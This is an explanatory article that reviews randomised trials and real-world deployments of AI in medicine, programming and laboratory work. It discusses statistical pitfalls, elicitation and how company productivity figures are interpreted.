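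The failures also raise the cost per result. If unsuccessful attempts used as much computing as successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result rather than three. At the very rough prices Leech and colleagues give, that would be somewhere between $1,000 and $11,000, still cheap compared with months of a mathematician's salary.

An average rate can hide large differences between problems. A model that solved 350 of 1,000 easier problems and 22 of 3,000 harder ones would also solve 372 of 4,000, but its success rate would be 35% on the easier problems and under 1% on the harder ones. A mathematician who wants to use the model on a hard problem needs the rate for hard problems. Outsiders couldn't measure that rate in October because OpenAI hadn't released the model.

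Low success rates matter less in mathematics than in most other work because answers can be easy to check. If the proof checker Lean rejects nine proofs and accepts the tenth, the nine failures waste only computing time. Someone who asks for a forecast or a legal opinion has no such checker and must decide whether to rely on the answer before knowing if it is right. In those fields, a few impressive successes are a poor guide to a system's reliability without a record of all its answers.

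## Randomised trials

Forecasting contests and open problems show what an AI system can do on its own. But most doctors, programmers and patients use AI as a tool, and how much it helps depends on how they use it. Researchers can measure its effect with a randomised trial.

### What chance assignment adds

If a programmer uses AI for jobs that take an hour and does three-hour jobs without it, the records will show that jobs with AI take a third of the time, even if AI saves no time. Tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI for each job removes this problem. Over many jobs, both groups get about the same mix of easy and hard ones. The groups also become similar in ways nobody thought to measure.

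A properly randomised trial can still have a small sample and an unrealistic task, for example if it tests a few doctors on written cases.

Most trials also compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, so they don't test the headline claim that AI beats experts. A model can outscore doctors and still help them little, because they may reject its good advice or accept its bad advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how often doctors rejected correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. Forty-six doctors answered an average of 16 questions each, unaided and with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 64% of the time. If a cited source supported the model's advice, doctors adopted correct advice 77% of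 the time instead of 34%, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%.

Those rates let us calculate how much of a model's accuracy carries over to a doctor's final answers. Suppose a doctor alone would get 70 of 100 cases right, and the model gets 65 of those 70 and 25 of the other 30 right, for a score of 90. If the doctor treated all the model's advice as these doctors treated advice without support, the doctor would score about 78. If the doctor treated it as they treated supported advice, the score would be about 86, despite the doctor accepting more of the model's errors. Both scores are above the doctor's 70 but below the model's 90.

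### Children's cataracts

One early trial did put AI in the doctor's place. CC-Cruiser is a Chinese system that looks for cataracts in photographs of children's eyes and recommends surgery or follow-up. In an early contest that IEEE Spectrum described, it performed about as well as three ophthalmologists (an expert, a competent doctor and a novice) on 50 cases. The trial then assigned 350 children at five Chinese clinics to either CC-Cruiser or a senior consultant. Nagendran and colleagues set its results beside those of an earlier study without randomisation:

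| | AI, earlier study | AI, trial | Senior consultants, trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Correct treatment advice | 93% | 71% | 97% |

The system did clearly worse than the clinicians in the trial, after earlier appearing to match them. Its specificity for treatment advice was only 44%, so it presumably recommended surgery for more than half of the eyes that needed only follow-up.

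The drop came with a change in patients and clinics. Randomisation didn't cause it, since assigning children by chance can't make software less accurate. According to *Improving the Generalizability of Infantile Cataracts Detection*, the images used to train CC-Cruiser came from a single eye centre. A later set from four other hospitals, collected over the same months as the trial, came from children who were about two years older on average. The trial was therefore also an external validation, and the system did badly. The tougher human baseline mattered less for diagnosis, because the AI would have matched the consultants if it had kept its earlier 98% accuracy.

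Researchers could have compared accuracy without randomising anyone, by having the AI and the consultants assess the same eyes. They needed separate groups to compare patients' experience of the service. The AI took 2.8 minutes per diagnosis, compared with 8.5 for the consultants, and families in the AI group were slightly more satisfied.

The other trial published by 2019 tested AI as an assistant in 1,058 colonoscopy patients and had much better results. With software that sounded an alert when it detected a polyp, doctors found precancerous growths in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it.

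### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening also tested AI as an assistant to radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,934 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

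| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after screening | 82 | 93 |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, shown in the last row. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI-supported service passed the non-inferiority test. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%. This overstates the evidence, because the interval includes zero change.

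The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared over the next two years. Since the two groups were nearly the same size and similar at the start, most of the additional cancers probably would not have appeared within two years, though some of the difference could be chance. Finding such cancers early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for tumours that would never have caused harm, and sensitivity rises in either case.

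Earlier tests gave less reason to expect an improvement. In the studies Freeman and colleagues reviewed, no system was as accurate as two radiologists working together. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compared AI alone with the first radiologist on an enriched set of past mammograms. At the same specificity, the AI detected 68.3% of cancers and the radiologist 68.6%.

AI and radiologists can be equally accurate overall but find different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 Danish screenings. With its threshold set to match the radiologists' specificity, the AI was comparable to first readers overall. It flagged fewer of the cancers that screening had caught (1,156 against 1,252), but more of those that were found later (117 against 39). That difference may be why AI and radiologists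 did so well together in the Swedish trial.

The advantage was therefore larger in the trial than in the retrospective tests, but the trial measured radiologists using AI. Gommers told ecancer that the study doesn't support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial is good evidence for the smaller claim, with large practical value, that radiologists using AI find at least as many cancers with less reading (44% less in an interim analysis). The result comes from one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

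Gommers and colleagues were also patient with their early results. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, notes that the difference just missed statistical significance and that the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

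### Doctors with GPT-4

Language models made the difference between how well AI performs alone and how much it helps doctors much more visible. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

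Blinded graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases, and its estimated lead over the unaided doctors was 16 points.

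GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it, but doctors who used it scored only 2 points higher. The 16-point figure is less reliable because the researchers ran GPT-4 on the six cases only three times, and the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points. The marking scheme may also have favoured GPT-4, which can write out the evidence for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while a doctor who is short of time may leave out points that seem obvious. The researchers had also refined GPT-4's prompt, whereas the doctors had no training in prompting, and 29 of the 50 had never used such models or used them less than once a month.

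Later trials found more benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage the patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. *From Tool to Teammate* addressed the complaint about prompting by giving doctors a customised GPT-4 instructed to work through the diagnosis with them. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises these trials, doctors did better with this AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

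Citing Goh and colleagues as proof that language models don't help doctors is therefore out of date. The finding that has held up better is that doctors working on written cases have not reliably improved on what the model could do alone. Whether doctors should therefore be left out is a separate question.

### Medical advice for the public

Patients know less medicine than doctors, so they are less able to judge a model's advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

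Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
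| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People with AI were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if 34% of the answers from people with AI included a relevant condition, about 48% of the control group's would have.

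The first three rows show where information was lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they saw the whole scenario, but only 69% in conversation. The rate fell by about 26 points largely because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

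At least another 34 points were lost after the model had named a relevant condition. Models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 39% were right, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. A doctor might have recognised which suggestion fitted the symptoms, but most participants evidently couldn't.

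Some of the fault lay with the models. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The drop from 95% is probably somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted if any condition in it was right, which rewards long lists, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average. They were also acting out someone else's symptoms for £2.25, so some may not have tried very hard. But the control group had the same pay and scoring rule, and it still did better. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the one between participants and models, because participants were randomly assigned to their groups.

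Tests without human participants would have missed the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered that scenario correctly. They also replaced the participants with language models acting as patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results for individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

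### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's trial of AI coding tools is well known partly because the participants misjudged their own results. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task.

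Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

In earlier experiments cited by Becker and colleagues, AI saved programmers 56% and 21% of their time on tasks that researchers had set. The trial behind the 21% figure was also randomised, so randomisation doesn't explain why METR's trial found a slowdown instead. The tasks and the people are more likely explanations. The 56% figure came from asking programmers to write a basic web server, a standard exercise that probably appears many times in a model's training data. METR's participants were changing projects that averaged over a million lines of code, and they had detailed knowledge of those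 projects that the AI lacked. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

The finding applies to a small group in an unusual position, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to new projects or unfamiliar code. The lower end of the interval is also close to zero. The misjudgement deserves wider attention because many claims about AI and productivity rely on people's own estimates of the time they save.

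METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, says that the original group's estimate was essentially unchanged. This appears to be a misreading of the sign, because the estimate had changed from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving. METR calls the new data only very weak evidence of the size of the saving, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

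### Beginners in a laboratory

Trials can also test whether AI gives people abilities that might be dangerous. Researchers worry that a model with expert knowledge of biology could help a novice do harmful work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models helped novices in a physical laboratory. They chose the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test.

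For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on a set of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. The assessors didn't know who had used AI. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That result doesn't rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even if they didn't finish.

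AI made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory, although the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio. The ratio of the percentages is about 3.5, which is still above the top of the laboratory trial's interval.

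Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think that it helped them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. That makes sense if much of the difficulty lay in manual skills, which are easier to learn from a video than from text.

### Outdated models, little practice and missing control groups

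People who expect more from AI have a fair complaint about all these trials, which is that the models are old by the time anyone reads the results:

| Trial | When participants used AI | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | November–December 2023 | October 2024 | 10 months |
| Bean and colleagues | August–October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 months |
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | 1 month |
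| Hong and colleagues | June–August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |

Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, so the estimates are out of date. METR's original participants apparently went from losing time with AI to saving time with it in about a year. The 19% slowdown is therefore not a reliable estimate for programming in late 2026, and the laboratory trial is not reassuring evidence about what current models could do for a novice.

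But better knowledge alone can't fix every failure. The models in Bean and colleagues' trial already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when working alone, so more medical knowledge could raise that rate by at most five percentage points. To help the trial's participants, a model would have to ask about missing symptoms and make clear which of its suggestions mattered most. Newer models may well do both, but exam scores can't show whether they do.

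These trials give little support to the objection that participants needed more practice with AI. Goh and colleagues estimated a gain of 5 points for doctors who used language models more than monthly and none for the others, but both intervals were wide and included zero. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with the main coding tool. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training, and people who used the models more were not significantly more successful on the only task for which the team checked this. That last finding is weak evidence, though, because the heavy users may have been the people who were struggling.

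How much practice participants should have depends on what the trial is for. A hospital that plans to give its staff a chatbot without training them to use it needs to know how well they perform with it untrained. A developer that wants to know how much a determined person could achieve with its model should test people who have had months to learn to use it.

The hardest problem is that participants may refuse to work without AI, which can undermine randomisation. In METR's follow-up, between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

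Leaving tasks out of a study can bias its results substantially. A programmer might have eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI would then cut the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the study, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much time AI saves.

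Refusal doesn't prove a large benefit either. The programmers in the 2025 trial also believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and some said working with it took less effort. People may reasonably prefer easier work even if it takes longer.

METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but someone who won't give up AI for half of their tasks is even less likely to give it up for all of them. A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical safety, describes a trial that asked participants to give up AI for much less of their work. In April 2026, 101 doctors each worked through two written cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked, including other AI products. Few doctors would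 refuse to do two cases without AI, and the last two cases show how doctors work when they can choose their own tools. But asking so little of each doctor meant using written cases again instead of patients.

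## Observation of systems in use

Even a large trial follows a limited number of people for a limited time. If a harm affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 patients in its AI group has only about a 39% chance of including at least one case. If a hospital network uses the same system on 500,000 patients, there should be about 50 cases.

Everyday use also shows whether staff ignore the system, whether it fits the way they work, and whether its accuracy drifts as patients and habits change. The cases may differ from those in the test. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography software was more sensitive than the first radiologist on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service (54.1% against 43.7%). When the researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care,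 the data had shifted enough that the software's threshold needed resetting.

Records of everyday use are much weaker evidence of cause than randomized trials, because who uses the AI is rarely random. Hospitals that buy it may differ from those that don't, and a comparison of results before and after a hospital adopts it also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

### Computer-aided mammography

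In 1998, long before deep learning, American regulators approved the first software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms. It marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist decided whether to act on them. The approval followed promising studies in which radiologists read selected sets of images.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them with cancers that screening had originally missed. With CAD software, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but the share of healthy women they recalled for more tests also rose, from 17% to 24%. In that test set, they recalled about two more healthy women for each additional cancer they found. If the same changes held in ordinary screening, where about five women in 1,000 have cancer, radiologists would recall about 140 more healthy women for each additional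 cancer found.

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

The results in practice were disappointing. Researchers followed 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the 84.0% figure came from only 156 women with cancer, too few to rule out chance. In a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, sensitivity did not change and specificity fell by only half a percentage point.

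The first studies included older film mammograms, and early users may have needed practice with the software. A later comparison covered about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year of using the software did not change the results.

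These results don't prove that the software made radiologists worse. Among radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with the software, but they typically used it for 93% of their mammograms, and the few they read without it may have been unusual. Still, a large benefit would probably have shown up in that many mammograms. Today's systems use different technology, and the Swedish randomised trial is much better evidence about them.

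### Sepsis alerts

Epic, which sells electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model scored 0.63 on the same ranking measure as the pneumonia network; guessing scores 0.5. The paper called this "substantially worse" than Epic's own figures. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

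Part of the disagreement was about the reference standard. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about when it begins. The model also used antibiotic orders in its predictions, so some warnings may have come after a doctor already suspected an infection.

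One hospital's result wasn't a reliable guide to another's either. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the first model scored from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests.

Epic's second version, from 2022, can adjust to each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits and stays at four American health systems:

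| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own tests | not given | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Outside test at four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

This time the results supported the developer's figures, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only warnings issued before doctors had ordered antibiotics or the usual tests for sepsis.

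Accuracy on this scale still left nurses and doctors with many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or face far more alerts. The Michigan figures also leave out the 30% of sepsis patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, a group the model can't score reliably.

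Using a model can also change the data used to judge it. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, so a false alarm can be counted as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which is some reassurance. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

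### Eye screening in Thailand

Software can also be accurate but hard to use. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Every photograph in that test was clear enough to grade.

Clinics also have to deal with photographs that an AI system can't grade. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used Google's system for grading eye photographs. Poor image quality and unreliable internet connections limited what the system could do, although similar software had matched specialists in tests. If a system can't grade a fifth of patients' photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives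 a correct result for only 76% of patients, but its accuracy would be 95% in a test that used only gradable photographs.

Without the system, however, patients had to wait for a specialist's verdict. A nurse looked at each photograph first and then sent it to an ophthalmologist, and Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess the images. A system that gives most patients an immediate answer could improve on that service even if it fails on some photographs.

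The software remained accurate with new patients. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 people in Thailand, it was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. About 32% of the patients needed a referral, including people with ungradable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

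### The German mammography programme

AI did well in a German study of everyday breast cancer screening, but the study also shows how misleading raw records can be. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged mammograms that looked clearly normal. If a radiologist passed a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look.

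Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use the AI. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it. During the study, the team learned that some radiologists were reading the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI software and then switching to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This left the comparison group with more of the likely cancers.

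The team therefore changed its analysis. It gave most weight to cases that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more (interval 5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
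| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer (interval 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more) |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers found and turned a large increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The reasons for it are convincing, and several other methods gave nearly the same result. But the adjustment can only correct for recorded differences. If radiologists also moved the most worrying of the untagged mammograms to their old software, the study would still understate how many more cancers they found with AI, and would also understate the recall rate with AI.

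The alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of those cancers might have been found anyway, since a second radiologist read the same images. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer.

More than half of the additional cancers were confined to the milk ducts, and some of these would never have caused harm. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Two to three years of follow-up should show whether earlier detection prevented later cancers. Some researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. However, the Swedish trial, in which random assignment ruled out this kind of selection, also found more cancers with AI.

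### An AI safety net in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult software uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

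*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits. Penda had given the software to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic, so the study provides stronger evidence of cause than the German one. Doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits in the AI group had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% in the other group, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

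At first, clinicians often disregarded the alerts. The software also ran silently for the comparison group, so Penda could see what share of visits ended with an unresolved red alert. In the first weeks, it was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, so the main result reflects the software and the coaching together.

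The raters also judged only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompted clinicians to record more, and their notes were longer, so some visits may have looked better without the care being better. Among the roughly 39% of patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without it said they didn't feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

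The main outcome of a separate trial was patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's.

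Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, but patients did not clearly do better. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is accurate about the ratings but leaves out the patient outcomes.

One possible reason is that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only 20% of them fully and ignored 23%. This trial offered no extra incentives to use the software. It was also too small to show whether the AI causes rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm that they attributed to the AI, but they cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

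### What company output figures measure

Outside medicine, the most prominent evidence from everyday use often comes from the companies that sell AI. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its headline figure from the company's securities filing. According to the filing, the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was also over 45 times the 2024 level.

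These figures are good evidence that Anthropic's engineers find Claude very useful, because the engineers have to keep working with the code they accept. But the figures don't compare Claude with an expert. Nobody reports how well engineers would have done the same tasks, and people still direct and review much of the work. The figures also don't measure how much Claude decides about what to build.

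The two figures are hard to interpret even as measures of volume. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of 45 times as much code, each engineer would still be writing 4.5 times as much as in 2024. That seems unlikely when engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. Either Claude's share is well above 90%, or the two figures count code differently. Also, 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much useful software, since one programmer may need 50 lines for a job that takes another 500.

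High adoption and revenue are also poor evidence of a system's ability. Insurers' payments helped computer-aided mammography spread to most American screening, where it cost over $400 million a year without a measurable gain in accuracy. Customers may choose AI because it is cheap, fast or available at night, and those can be good reasons even if an expert would do better work. Low adoption is equally poor evidence that a system lacks ability. Clinicians used an earlier version of AI Consult in only about 60% of visits, partly because they had to stop and click a button.

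Companies could learn much more from records they may already have:

- every task they gave the AI, including those it failed or someone abandoned
- the time people spent on instructions, checking and corrections
- faults that appeared later, with their cost
- the same information for comparable tasks that people did without AI.

The last item is the hardest because people and AI rarely get the same mix of work. If engineers keep the difficult jobs for themselves, the AI's changes may cause fewer faults than theirs even if engineers would have done better on the same jobs. A company could test this by randomly assigning a small share of tasks to engineers or the AI and having reviewers judge the results without knowing who did the work. It could also pay people to repeat a sample of the AI's tasks, which would give each one a human version for comparison, as every project in the Remote Labor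 Index has.

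## Arguments against applying the medical standard everywhere

The medical reviews focused mainly on faults that make AI seem better than it is, but a study can also make AI seem worse. Waiting for better evidence also has a downside, because trials are slow and some decisions are urgent.

### Tests that underrate AI

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 language models 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. News reports focused on the models' weakness at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. HealthDay (2026) reported that every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. In Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, Marc Succi, one of the researchers, linked differential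 diagnosis to an "art of medicine" that AI can't currently replicate.

Rao and colleagues tested the models under restrictions that most users don't face. They turned off web search and left off the reasoning setting in models that had one, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering. This is an example of weak elicitation, which means testing a model with worse prompts, weaker tools or less computing time than its users could give it. The team wanted an even comparison between models, and they describe the results as a baseline "rather than maximal achievable performance".

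The scoring was also strict, because the questions asked for every answer that applied and a response got full credit only if it included all the right options and none of the wrong ones. As with the GDP.pdf tasks, fairly good answers can get a low score under such a rule. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would fail 80% of the questions. The models' overall accuracy, which apparently gives credit for partly correct answers, was 81% to 90%.

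The study's main score also makes the models look further from perfect than their accuracy does. The score is the area of a five-sided shape that plots accuracy on five kinds of question, so it grows with the square of the accuracy. A model that was 88% accurate on all five would score 0.77, about the same as the best model in the study. Models designed for reasoning averaged 0.76 and the others 0.67, equivalent to roughly 87% and 82% accuracy. Since the reasoning models were mostly newer, reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

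Rao and colleagues contrast the models with clinicians who "preserve uncertainty and iteratively refine differential diagnoses", though they acknowledge that they didn't design the study to compare the two. That may describe good doctors, but no doctors took the study's test, so nobody knows how many would have picked exactly the right options. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring non-humans against an inflated idea of human ability.

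Rao says models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case", but in the Boston emergency room study, which did test doctors, o1's lead over them was largest when patients had just arrived. Much of this conflict could come from the scoring, because the Boston study counted a list of diagnoses as correct if it included the right one or something very close.

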